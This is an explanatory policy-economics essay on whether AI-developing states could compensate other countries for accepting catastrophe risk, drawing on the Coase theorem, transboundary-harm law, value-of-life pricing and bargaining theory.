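# Paying Other Countries to Accept AI Catastrophe Risk

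## What it means to pay a country to accept AI catastrophe risk

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI of its time, comes from a few companies, nearly all in the United States or China. Some researchers fear that such a system could escape human control, or help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and kill much or all of humanity. The dead would include people in countries such as Kenya and Peru, whose governments had no say in the decisions that led to the catastrophe. One conceivable remedy is for the countries that build frontier AI (developer states) to compensate the rest (non-developer states) with money, company shares, access to the technology or some other benefit, in return for their agreement to bear the risk.

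Nobody can measure that danger, and individual researchers' estimates of it range from near zero to near certainty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey, which asked 2,778 AI researchers about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. So 5% to 10% is a fair reading of the middle of surveyed opinion, though the answers are older than the AI systems of 2026 and are guesses without an agreed method behind them. Druzin and colleagues point out that most of the experts who warn of extinction say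 that the risk is unclear and that nobody can rule it out, not that it is likely.

### The Coase theorem, with cattle

An external cost is a harm, or a risk of harm, to people who took no part in the decision that caused it. The standard example is a factory whose smoke bothers the neighbours. Economists in the tradition of Arthur Pigou wanted governments to make the factory owner liable for the damage, tax the smoke, or keep factories out of residential districts. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected that stopping the smoke also harms the factory and its customers, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. He argued that under ideal conditions the two sides would reach this outcome by themselves.

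In an example from Coase, a cattle-raiser's animals stray onto a neighbouring farm. One steer destroys $1 of crops a year, two destroy $3 and three destroy $6, so the third steer alone does $3 of damage. Nobody builds a fence, because it would cost $9, more than the damage. To complete his example, suppose that each steer earns its owner $2.50 and that the pasture has room for three.

If the cattle-raiser is not legally liable for ruined crops, they would keep three steers. Removing the third would save the farmer $3 and cost the cattle-raiser only $2.50, so both gain if the farmer pays $2.75 to have it removed. It wouldn't make sense for the farmer to pay enough to remove the second, which does $2 of damage but earns the cattle-raiser $2.50. If the farmer can instead claim payment for all damage, the cattle-raiser still profits from the first steer ($2.50 against $1 in damages) and the second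 ($2.50 against $2), but would lose money on the third.

| | Law favours the cattle-raiser | Law favours the farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Steers kept | 2 | 2 |
| Payment | Farmer pays $2.75 | Cattle-raiser pays $3.00 |
| Cattle-raiser's yearly result | +$7.75 | +$2.00 |
| Farmer's yearly result, against no cattle at all | −$5.75 | $0 |
| Combined result | +$2.00 | +$2.00 |

The herd is the same size either way, and that size makes the two of them best off in total. Only the split of the money between them changes, and the change is large.

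The economist George Stigler named this result the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook, and dozens of inconsistent versions have circulated since. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020) offers a logically valid version, in which rational people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient outcome regardless of who starts with the right. The stronger claim that they will reach the *same* outcome requires further assumptions, including that a lack of wealth doesn't limit how much people can pay for what they value. For example, a poor farmer who cannot raise $2.75 will live with three steers, however much the crops matter.

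The assumption that bargaining costs nothing includes several conditions. Somebody must clearly hold the right, since otherwise, as Coase noted, there is nothing to trade. The parties must be able to find one another, negotiate, write down the terms and check compliance, all at little expense. They need roughly the same information, and the contract must be binding. Laboratory experiments support the last two conditions fairly well. In those that Medema reviews, bargaining tended to work less well when one side had private knowledge of the payoffs or when contracts were only loosely enforceable, although one study with private information still supported the theorem. Uncertainty did less harm than private information. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since nobody knows the probability of disaster, but discouraging because companies keep some of what they know about their own models private.

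Bargaining can go worse in real disputes than in the laboratory. Medema also describes a study by Ward Farnsworth of 20 lawsuits over nuisances such as noise and smells, in which the court had given one side a clear right and bargaining looked easy. The lawyers reported no attempt to bargain after judgment in any of the cases. They blamed hostility between the parties and their clients' unwillingness to accept cash in exchange for putting up with a nuisance.

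### Who gains from frontier AI and who bears the risk

In the AI case, the developer state is in the cattle-raiser's position. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., January 2025) mainly counted the United States and China as developer states, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to join them. A developer state gets company profits, tax revenue and an advantage over its rivals. Other countries also gain, through better medicine or cheaper services, though perhaps later and less. Coase's point about two-way harm applies here too, because slowing AI down would delay those gains for everyone.

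Unlike the cattle owner in the farm example, the United States and China would suffer some of the harm themselves, because an AI catastrophe would kill Americans and Chinese too. Their governments therefore have their own reasons to be careful. The external cost is only the part of the risk that falls on other people, but that part is large. The United States and China together hold about a fifth of the world's population, so a joint decision that gave full weight to every American and Chinese life would still leave out roughly four lives in five. If the United States decided alone and counted only its own citizens, it would leave out more than nineteen in twenty.

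The number of victims also makes the theorem harder to apply, since this bargain involves nearly two hundred governments rather than two neighbours. Coase thought that when smoke affects a great many people, direct government regulation might well work better than private deals, because a government can issue rules and has police to enforce them. No government has that power over the United States and China. An AI catastrophe might also destroy the courts and treasuries that any promise of payment relies on.

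### What international law requires of a developer state

In the farm example, the outcome depended on the starting point set by law. For AI, the closest existing rule is the duty to prevent cross-border harm, which requires a state to take care that activities on its territory do not seriously damage other countries. The International Court of Justice has confirmed that this duty, as it applies to the environment, is part of international law. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that writes down and develops international law, set out a detailed version in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001).

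The draft articles would suit AI in several ways. They apply to lawful activities, and they cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of lesser harm, so a risk of extinction would not be excluded for being small. Risk is judged by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, and after years of public warnings a developer state could hardly claim it was unaware of the risk.

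The resulting obligations are modest, however. Under the *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), reprinted by the Centre for International Law, a state whose own assessment shows a significant risk must notify the countries in danger, give them the relevant technical information and wait up to six months for their reply. It must hold consultations if they ask. If the talks fail, it may still authorise the activity, as long as it takes their interests into account. It may also withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, which for frontier AI is much of what another government would want to see. The International Law Commission states that endangered countries get no veto, and that the duty requires diligent effort but does not guarantee that harm will be prevented.

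None of the articles requires payment for bearing a risk. One even lists, among the factors to weigh in consultations, how much the endangered country is willing to contribute to the cost of prevention, which is close to the farmer paying to shrink the herd.

It is also doubtful whether the articles cover AI. They apply only to harm that arises through the "physical consequences" of an activity, a limit the Commission adopted to exclude the effects of economic and monetary policy. In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the risk that the stockpile explodes by accident, but not the risk that somebody uses the weapons in a war. The articles would plainly cover a data centre that poisoned a river. A model that supplied instructions for making a virus, or broke into a foreign power grid, is a much harder case, because a developer state could reasonably argue that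 the harm does not result from the physical nature of training a model. The articles are not a treaty either, and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a web page last updated in 2015, lists no agreement based on them.

Some legal opinion is moving towards a stricter duty. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the International Court of Justice has accepted that a state fails in its duty of diligence if it disregards plausible indications of a risk of serious or irreversible harm. The court's opinion concerned the climate, so it would apply to AI only by analogy. Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that states already have an obligation to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They derive it from the precautionary principle (that lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the harm may be irreversible)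 and from the human right to life, but concede that no legal framework for this threat currently exists. If courts accepted the argument, it would help a country that wants less risk, but it would do little for a developer state that wants to buy permission to carry on, because that state would have to reduce the danger whether or not it had paid anyone.

Any compensation has to be paid beforehand, because liability after the event is not enough. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that the debate on AI liability remains mostly within national borders and that no single state could repair the damage from a catastrophe. After extinction, there would be nobody left to sue.

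No clear international rule currently requires a developer state to ask other countries first or pay them. It is like the cattle-raiser who owes nothing for the crops his cattle destroy, except that no law has granted it the right to impose the risk.

### A gift, a payment for acquiescence and a payment for restraint

Most writing on transfers from developer states to other countries calls them benefit sharing, a term that covers bargains with very different effects on the risk of AI catastrophe. These bargains can be distinguished by what the giver receives.

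The giver of a gift receives nothing in return. Dennis and colleagues, who surveyed proposals for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, describe two motives for giving: to speed up growth in low- and middle-income countries, and to let those countries develop and regulate AI on their own terms. A gift may do much good, but it does not by itself lower catastrophe risk, and sharing powerful systems widely could raise it.

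A payment for restraint buys a reduction in the danger. In the GovAI survey, the recipient is usually the one that holds back. A developer state might share its profits and useful technologies with countries that would otherwise start risky AI programmes, or make access to them conditional on following international safety standards. The survey compares this with Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. Endangered countries could also pay a developer state to slow down or take more precautions.

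Under a payment for acquiescence, the developer state continues as before and the recipient agrees not to oppose or obstruct it, though the recipient need not approve. The danger stays the same, or grows if the recipient's opposition would have slowed development. Economists have used the same word in discussing divorce. Where the law requires both spouses to consent, the one who wants to leave may have to pay the other. Medema quotes Gary Becker and two co-authors on "compensation of a spouse to induce acquiescence" as an example of the Coase theorem. Many American states later let one spouse end a marriage alone. An early study by Elizabeth Peters found that divorce rates in those states were not significantly different but that settlements were smaller. Later researchers disputed the finding on divorce rates. The smaller settlements fit the theory's prediction that a party whose consent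 is unnecessary can expect to be paid less for it. Non-developer states are mostly in that position today.

Hardly any published proposal sets out to pay countries to accept a risk of extinction. The closest suggestion in the GovAI survey is that developer states might share benefits "in exchange" for diplomatic support on AI and other matters, but a vote at the United Nations is much less than an agreement to bear such a risk. Payment for acquiescence is therefore largely an analytical construct, though it has a practical use because a gift can become such a payment. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to press weaker ones into policies against their own interests. A government whose hospitals and tax offices run on American or Chinese systems will think hard before objecting to how those systems are made.

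The survey sorts what a developer state can hand over into three classes. Financial proceeds include cash transfers, shares in AI companies and payments from a global fund. Access means use of finished systems, for instance through lower prices in poorer countries or models that anyone may download. Development resources are the computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of model training that a country needs to build AI itself. Some of these benefits would spread without any agreement. In their summary of the survey, Clare, Manning and Dennis note that people in over 150 countries have downloaded openly available models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling fast. Only what a country receives beyond that can count as payment, and how much it would need depends on how its people value the risk.

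## Working out the lowest payment a country could accept

Willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which someone would agree to bear a risk. For a country, it is the sum that would leave people no worse off than if the risky AI development had never happened. A government that cannot stop the danger might settle for much less, so willingness to accept is useful for judging whether a payment compensates people, but not for predicting what their government will agree to.

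Economists have a standard way to price small risks of death, and it gives a usable first estimate for a 1% risk of extinction. The estimate gets worse as the risk grows, and above a certain level the method gives no price.

### From a small risk to a 1% risk

People trade money against danger when they take a hazardous job for higher pay. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) notes that, according to official US figures, the average resident would pay nearly $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Ten thousand such people would together pay nearly $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. This total is called the value of a statistical life. It applies to small risks and doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for that amount.

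In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applied this rate to AI. Americans consume about $56,000 a head each year, so $10 million is about 180 years' consumption. If the catastrophe is ten years away, someone who is 40 today would lose 30 years of life instead of 40, which cuts the value to $7.5 million. Discounting the future at 1% a year reduces it further, to about 120 years' consumption. A 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing 1.2 years' consumption if the danger is a decade away and 1.8 years' if it is immediate, or between $67,000 and $100,000 for an American.

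The method extrapolates a long way, from a risk of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, by assuming that people want a hundred times as much money for a hundred times the risk. There is little evidence for this assumption in poorer countries. Of the 18 surveys from these countries that Robinson and colleagues examined, ten tested whether people would pay more for a bigger reduction in risk. Six of those ten found a significant difference, but it was often less than proportional to the change in risk.

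Covid-19 is the closest thing to a large-scale test. Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. At 180 years' consumption per life, avoiding a 0.3% risk of death would be worth more than half a year's consumption. The comparison is loose, since the disease mostly killed older people and nobody chose 4% as the right amount to lose. But it is a reason not to treat the 1.2 to 1.8 years as a measurement.

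### The price per person and in total

In a country where annual consumption is $2,000 per person, the same multiples give a price of $2,400 to $3,600 per person for a 1% risk. If the country has 50 million people, the total payment is $120 billion to $180 billion.

About 6.4 billion people live outside the United States and China. If they consume $5,000 each per year on average, which is a round assumption, their total annual consumption is $32 trillion, and compensating them for a 1% risk would cost between $38 trillion and $58 trillion. The American and Chinese economies together produce roughly $50 trillion a year. Spread over ten years, the compensation would take about a tenth of that output each year, far more than any AI company has pledged.

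The price is for accepting a single 1% risk over the whole period. If the risk were 1% every year, the developer states would owe a similar sum every year, so a contract would have to state the total risk and the dates it covers.

### Why poor countries look cheap

The calculation above assumes that a life is worth 180 years' local consumption everywhere, so that its value in dollars falls in step with income. Robinson and colleagues give the usual formula for carrying a value from one country to another:

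value in new country = value in base country × (income in new country ÷ income in base country)^e

The exponent e is the income elasticity, which measures how fast the value of a life changes with income. If e is 1, the two change in proportion. If e is above 1, a life in a poor country is valued at fewer years of local income than a life in a rich one. The reasoning is that people who spend most of their money on food and shelter can spare a smaller share for safety. Recent reviews recommend an e between 1.0 and 1.2 for poorer countries. The 15 plausible estimates that Robinson and colleagues collected imply an average of 1.5.

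With the United States as the base and consumption standing in for income, this choice changes the price about fivefold for the country that consumes $2,000 a head:

| Income elasticity | Value of a statistical life | Same value in years of local consumption | Price of a 1% risk, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $360,000 | 180 | $2,400 to $3,600 |
| 1.2 | $185,000 | 92 | $1,230 to $1,850 |
| 1.5 | $68,000 | 34 | $450 to $680 |

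There is almost no direct evidence for choosing between these rows. Robinson and colleagues searched for studies from 172 countries and found 26 good enough to consider. These came from 15 countries, none of which is still classed as low-income. They then set aside 12 of the 27 estimates as implausibly high or low. Any estimate of what the poorest people in the world would accept is therefore extrapolated from what richer people pay.

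Other sources give a similar range. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* scales an American value by income and gets an average of $107,000 for low-income countries, or about $1,070 for a 1% risk. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* pools 277 studies from 49 countries and puts the average for low- and middle-income countries at about $1 million, or about $10,000 for a 1% risk. The OECD advises scaling this figure down for countries poorer than the group average.

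The estimate also depends on how incomes are converted to dollars. Income per head in India in 2015 was $1,600 at market exchange rates but $6,060 after adjusting for the lower cost of living. The market rate is the right one for calculating a cash payment, because a dollar buys more in India. That advantage doesn't apply if the payment is in something priced in dollars, such as subscriptions to an American AI system.

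The low figures for poor people's lives partly reflect how the studies work, which is a separate issue from whether the figures are fair. The studies mostly measure what people can afford to give up for safety, and someone with $2,000 a year cannot give up much, however badly they want to live. The OECD accepts that using a common value for all the affected countries can sometimes be justified. If everyone outside the United States and China received the American price of $100,000 for a 1% risk, the total would be $640 trillion, or nearly 13 years of the two countries' combined output.

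### Accepting a risk costs more than removing one

Most studies measure what people would pay to remove a risk, because governments usually want to know whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Setting a payment for acquiescence requires knowing what people would demand to take on a risk, known as their willingness to accept. The two amounts often differ widely. Robinson and colleagues left out surveys of willingness to accept, partly because researchers consider them less reliable and do not understand the gap well.

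Part of the gap arises because people can't pay more than they own but can demand any amount. This limit hardly matters for a 1% risk, but it matters a great deal for the 5% or 10% that the median AI researcher gave in the 2023 survey (see the table below). Since the estimates above come mostly from willingness to pay, they are more likely to be too low than too high.

### Benefits that would arrive anyway

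Gains that would reach a country without any agreement do not count as payment, but they offset some of the harm if they depend on the risky development. In the country that consumes $2,000 per person, a price of $2,400 to $3,600 per person spread over 40 years is $60 to $90 a year. If risky AI would raise each person's consumption by $40 a year without an agreement, the developer states would need to add only $20 to $50 a year.

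The size of this deduction depends on what would happen otherwise. If slower and safer development would bring the same gains five years later, the deduction should include only the value of getting them five years sooner. A developer state has an interest in comparing its AI with a world that has no AI, so a non-developer state should check which comparison an offer uses.

The calculation also has to subtract ordinary economic growth. People who expect to become richer without AI gain less from a payment than its size suggests, because they could eventually have bought some of the same things anyway. This effect is large over a lifetime, and Jones includes it when calculating the limits for acceptable risk.

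### Whether to count future generations

The prices so far cover only the remaining lives of people alive today, but extinction would also prevent later generations from being born. Jones makes a modest allowance for this by counting one future generation, equal in size to the present one. Each of its members would lose a whole life, about twice as much as someone alive today, so the value at stake triples. The price in the poor country rises to between $7,200 and $10,800 per person, and the total for everyone outside the United States and China rises to between $115 trillion and $173 trillion.

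If a country counts every future generation equally, with no discount for time, there may be no payment it could accept. In Jones's model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, final version published in 2024), the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, unless AI also makes people live longer. A negotiator has no neutral way to choose how to weigh future generations, and this choice affects the lowest acceptable payment more than most of the other numbers do.

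### When no payment is enough

The lowest acceptable payment for a 10% risk is more than ten times the payment for a 1% risk, so the simple method, which multiplies by exactly ten, sets it too low. Each extra dollar does less good than the one before, while each extra percentage point of risk threatens the whole of a person's life, so at some point extra money can no longer make up for the added risk.

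Economists describe the benefit that a person gets from consuming an amount c in a year with a utility function. A common choice is

u(c) = a + c^(1−k)/(1−k)

where k measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, a is a constant, and being dead counts as zero. When k is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as c grows, so utility rises towards a but never reaches it. With k = 2, for instance, each doubling of consumption closes half the remaining distance to the ceiling.

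To find how far a person's utility is below the ceiling, we set their present consumption at 1. Their utility today is then a − 1/(k−1). One extra unit of consumption is worth one unit of utility at this level, so today's utility also equals v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Therefore, a = v + 1/(k−1).

Now suppose that a developer state imposes a risk p of immediate death and promises survivors unlimited consumption. The best that a person can expect is (1−p) × a. They are no worse off only if this is at least v, which gives

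p ≤ 1/((k−1)v + 1)

If a life with 40 years remaining is worth 180 years' consumption, each of those years is worth 180 ÷ 40 = 4.5 years' consumption. With k = 2, the highest utility that any amount of consumption could give is 5.5. The person already has 4.5, or 82% of that, so no payment can offset a risk above about 18%. The limit is 10% with k = 3 and 31% with k = 1.5.

Below the limit, the price climbs steeply. The next table uses v = 4.5 and shows lasting changes in yearly consumption.

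| Risk of death | Most a person would give up to remove it (k = 2) | Least extra they would need to accept it (k = 2) | Least extra they would need to accept it (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% | 18% | 31% | 38% |
| 10% | 31% | 100% | No amount |
| 15% | 40% | 386% | No amount |
| 20% | 47% | No amount | No amount |

For a 1% risk, a rise in consumption of about 5% over 40 years adds up to 1.9 years' consumption, close to the 1.8 years from the simple method. For a 10% risk with k = 2, people would need to consume twice as much for the rest of their lives. If these figures held everywhere outside the United States and China, the two countries would have to pay $32 trillion a year, about two thirds of their current output. They could hardly afford this unless AI had already made them several times richer.

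The formula simplifies the danger to a single, immediate event, after which survivors live out their normal lifespans with more to consume. It counts only each person's own life and assumes people weigh risks by the average outcome. It also assumes money cannot make people live longer, which is doubtful in a country where many die because they lack a clinic or clean water.

The value of v must also come from the country in question. A utility function fitted to American figures with k = 2 would absurdly imply that life on less than about $10,000 a year is not worth living. Most of Robinson and colleagues' plausible estimates for poorer countries were between about 40 and 107 years' income. Treating income as consumption and again dividing by 40 years gives a v between 1 and 2.7, and a limit for k = 2 between 27% and 50%. So poor people appear willing to accept larger risks as well as lower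 prices, but both conclusions rest on the same weak reason, that studies find poor people pay less for safety.

If k is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so a large enough payment can offset any risk short of certain death. Few people would say this is true of them. Most empirical estimates put k above 1, and Jones uses 2 as his standard value.

### What Jones found about growth and longer lives

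In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for the benefits of AI itself. His model compares two worlds. In one, consumption grows by 2% a year and AI poses no risk. In the other, AI raises growth to 10% a year, or makes consumption unlimited at once, but it also brings a one-time risk, at the start, of killing everyone. Jones values a year of life at 6 years' consumption and looks for the risk at which the two worlds are equally good. He also considers the case where AI cures enough diseases to halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

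| How fast extra consumption loses its value | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| k just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| k = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| k = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones's limits for unlimited consumption are lower than the formula in the last section would give, because the people in his model would have grown richer anyway. With v = 6, the formula allows a risk of 14% for k = 2 and 8% for k = 3. Jones's limits are half of the first figure and a third of the second. The same adjustment with v = 4.5 lowers the limits from 18% and 10% to about 9% and 3%. If the true risk is 5% to 10%, the middle of surveyed opinion, extra consumption alone probably cannot compensate people who value life as Americans do and expect ordinary growth.

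A simpler version of the model, in which AI adds to the danger every year it runs, shows how sensitive the high limits are to the assumed risk. With k = 1 and a risk of 1% a year, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption, but at 2% a year the best choice is not to run it at all. Nobody can tell a 1% yearly risk from a 2% one, so a deal that looks generous under one guess could be terrible under another that is just as reasonable.

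Longer lives change the result because they compensate people with more of what extinction would take from them. Someone with several televisions gets little from another one, but an extra year of life is worth about as much as the year before. Without discounting, a 1% risk takes an average of 0.4 years from a person with 40 years left, so about five more months of life would make up for it. A 10% risk would require about four and a half years, and ten extra years would make up for a 20% risk without any rise in consumption. The compensation in months is also the same for a Kenyan and an American with equal time left, which avoids putting a lower price on poor people's lives.

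For someone designing a payment, the paper's most useful result is probably that medicine could compensate for risks that money could not. But the medical gains must be very large and must actually happen. Jones's limits of 25% to 30% depend on AI doubling the human lifespan. The country must also be unable to get the same gains from slower development or existing drugs.

### A much stricter estimate

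Growiec and Prettner (2026) asked similar questions in *The Economics of p(doom)* and found that society should accept hardly any risk. In their main case, k is 1.5, people discount the future by 3% a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year after it takes over the main decisions in the economy. The largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is then 0.28%, and it falls to about 0.001% if k is 2.

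They also calculated how much people would give up to make AI safe. Even with k = 1, the case most favourable to taking risks, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They would give up at least 10% to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later.

These sacrifices are easier to bear than they sound because the people making them live in an economy that grows by 30% a year. Someone who gave up 87.5% of their consumption would return to today's level in about seven years. The result does not suggest that people now living on $2,000 a year would give up most of it.

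A bigger problem with the limit of 0.28% is that it depends on a very high value of life. The published results imply that a year of life in the main case is worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with 6 for Jones. At American levels of consumption, that values a statistical life at nearly $1 billion, about a hundred times the figure that American agencies use. The value is so high because the model sets the point at which life becomes worthless extremely low, as if a person who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on $1. With k = 1, the same assumption has a much smaller effect, and a year of life is worth about 11 years' consumption. Jones's limits fit what people pay for safety much better, so 0.28% is not a good basis for a price.

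Growiec and Prettner make two other points that do not depend on that assumption. People who risk death can expect their children and community to survive, whereas extinction leaves nobody, so humanity may have reason to be more cautious than individuals are about their own lives. Jones concedes that many people share this instinct and that it would lower his limits. Growiec and Prettner also note that the danger might build up over time, in which case a country that took a single payment for a one-time risk would have been paid too little.

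The same prices can guide spending on safety. In Jones's standard case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction. Safety spending could in principle remove half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on safety for ten years. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, though in a third of them it was zero because the risk was tiny or the spending did little good. In slides from August 2025, Jones said that spending about $100 billion a year was straightforward to justify. A developer state that had to compensate the rest of the world would have a far stronger reason to spend. On the estimate of $38 trillion to $58 trillion for a 1% risk, cutting the risk to 0.9% would save it between $3.8 trillion and $5.8 trillion.

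## Finding out whether a bargain is possible and who must agree

A payment can leave both sides better off only if the developer states gain more from going ahead than other countries would need in compensation. If those countries would need the estimated $38 trillion to $58 trillion for a 1% risk, risky development would have to be worth at least that much more to the United States and China than slower, safer development. If it is, both sides could accept a range of prices. The price they agree on depends more on what each side could do without a deal than on the harm.

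### How bargaining power sets the price

Suppose a risky AI project is worth 100 to a developer state, and everyone else would need 60 to make up for the danger. Going ahead then creates a net gain of 40. For now, we treat everyone else as a single party, the outsiders.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out a way to predict the price. It starts from each side's fallback, which is what that side gets if there is no agreement. Nash listed four conditions for a reasonable settlement: no other deal would be better for both parties, parties in identical positions gain equally, the units used to measure each side's gains don't affect the result, and removing options the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change it. He proved that only one rule meets all four, which is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If both sides value money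 in the same way, they split the joint gain equally.

If the outsiders have a veto and the two sides don't reach a deal, the project doesn't go ahead and neither side gains anything. With a payment of p, the developer gains 100 − p and the outsiders gain p − 60. These gains are equal when p is 80.

If the outsiders cannot obstruct the project, the developer gets its 100 anyway. Any payment would make it worse off, so it pays nothing.

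Most real cases lie in between. Suppose the outsiders could make the developer lose 10, perhaps by closing their markets to its companies, but would lose 2 themselves. Without a deal, the developer gets 90 and the outsiders lose 62. Paying the outsiders p leaves the developer better off by 10 − p and the outsiders better off by p + 2. These gains are equal when p is 4.

| Outsiders' power | Developer without a deal | Outsiders without a deal | Payment | Developer with a deal | Outsiders with a deal |
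|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 0 | 0 | 80 | +20 | +20 |
| Some obstruction | +90 | −62 | 4 | +96 | −56 |
| None | +100 | −60 | 0 | +100 | −60 |

Without a veto, the payment is half the difference between the developer's loss from obstruction and the outsiders' loss from it. The payment does not depend on the project's harm, so it would still be 4 if the harm were 600 instead of 60, even though the project would then destroy far more than it created. A signed agreement is therefore not evidence that a project is worth its risks.

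The harm can matter indirectly, by making a threat more believable. Once talks have failed, the outsiders gain nothing by spending 2 just to hurt the developer, so the developer may doubt that they would. But if obstruction also slowed the project enough to reduce the harm by 5, they would have good reason to obstruct, and the payment would rise to 6.5.

Equal splitting is also an assumption, and a government that urgently needs money may settle for less than half of the joint gain. If the outsiders got only a quarter of it, the payment would fall from 80 to 70 with a veto and from 4 to 1 with some obstruction.

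A payment of 4 is a fee for not getting in the way. Calling it compensation would be misleading, since it covers only a fifteenth of the harm. Even outsiders who could wipe out nearly all of the developer's 100, at no cost to themselves, would get just under 50. In this example, the payment reaches 60, the full harm, only if the outsiders have a veto or the developer is generous. A legal right to refuse would therefore be very valuable to non-developer states. Segal and Whinston (2013), in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, similarly describe property rights as the default position from which the parties bargain.

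Countries also differ greatly in their power to obstruct AI development. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, while Chad and Bolivia supply little that an AI company could not find elsewhere. A developer state that only wants to avoid obstruction needs to pay Taiwan and a few countries with similar power, but a deal meant to compensate people for the risk must also include countries like Chad and Bolivia.

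### Free riding on other countries' efforts

The outsiders are some 190 separate governments, and each may prefer to leave the hard bargaining to others. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, describes human survival as a global public good. If one country makes the world safer, every country benefits, so each has reason to hope that another will pay.

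In a deal for acquiescence, safety conditions are a public good but money is not. A developer state can pay Kenya without paying Peru, but if Kenya and its neighbours used their leverage to make the developer accept outside inspectors, Peru would be just as safe as they were. Each government is therefore tempted to drop its own objection in exchange for cash and let others insist on the inspectors. If most of them do this, the developer pays and the risk is unchanged.

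The Coase theorem concerns people who are already bargaining. Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does voluntary participation undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that earlier economists had overlooked the choice of whether to take part. In their model, each party first makes that choice on its own, and those who take part then bargain over something that would benefit everyone, including those who stayed out. Outcomes range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small bargaining costs can prevent the efficient ones.

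According to *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies* (Healy, 2007), the chance of an efficient outcome in this model falls as the group grows. Suppose, for example, that inspections are worth 1 to every government and that securing them costs 1.5, split equally among the governments that join. Two governments are enough to make the effort worthwhile. Each government joins with the same probability, set so that joining and staying out look equally good. The chance that at least two join is 50% with three governments, 24% with ten and about 20% with 190, even though the total value of the inspections rises from 3 to 190.

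Later work supports this pessimism. In *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation*, participation in an ideal bargaining forum falls as the number of parties rises. A looser arrangement, in which each party gives what it likes, can provide more because more parties join. The paper also cites experiments by Hong and Lim that support Dixit and Olson's simulations.

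Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, consider two objections to the model. One is that nobody can shut non-payers out, so property rights are not really clear. The other is that the model has efficient outcomes, and it is unclear why the parties could not coordinate on one. They reply with an example in which owners can exclude others. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. Together they should buy the good cable and gain 8 each. But if one family refuses to contribute, the other does best to buy the poor cable and then sell access. The family that refused gains 10, and the buyer gains 5.

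A country invited to help fund a shared AI system could make the same calculation and wait to buy access later. The example depends on the refusing family being able to ignore all offers until the cable is in place, while making none of its own. Ellingsen and Paltseva accept that the ban on making offers is debatable. In a later version of the work, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, they found that two parties always reach an efficient result but larger groups may not, because some members stay out on purpose.

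That finding favours regional blocs, since a few large parties have less opportunity to free ride than 190 small ones. Joining a bloc is voluntary, but the African Union and the European Union already exist, and their members have other reasons to stay. Majority voting would help only if the result bound countries that preferred to stay out. Dixit and Olson also found that a kind of coercion restores efficiency, but nobody can coerce sovereign states to negotiate this way. A standard tariff, meaning a published payment on the same terms for every country, would not improve safety by itself. It would help if the developer owed the payment only once a minimum number of countries had signed a treaty that included the inspections. A government might then sign because the deal could fail without it.

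### Holdouts when everyone must agree

If every country in the world must agree, none can free ride, but each government can threaten to block the deal unless it gets more. In the earlier example, the project gains 100 and does 60 of harm, leaving a net gain of 40. If each of 190 governments has its own veto, and all 191 parties split the net gain equally, the developer keeps about 0.2 and pays out 99.8. It would keep 6.7 if the governments negotiated as five regional blocs, and 20 if they negotiated as one. A developer that expects to keep 0.2 has little reason to start talks, so blocs make a deal more likely even though they reduce what the outsiders receive.

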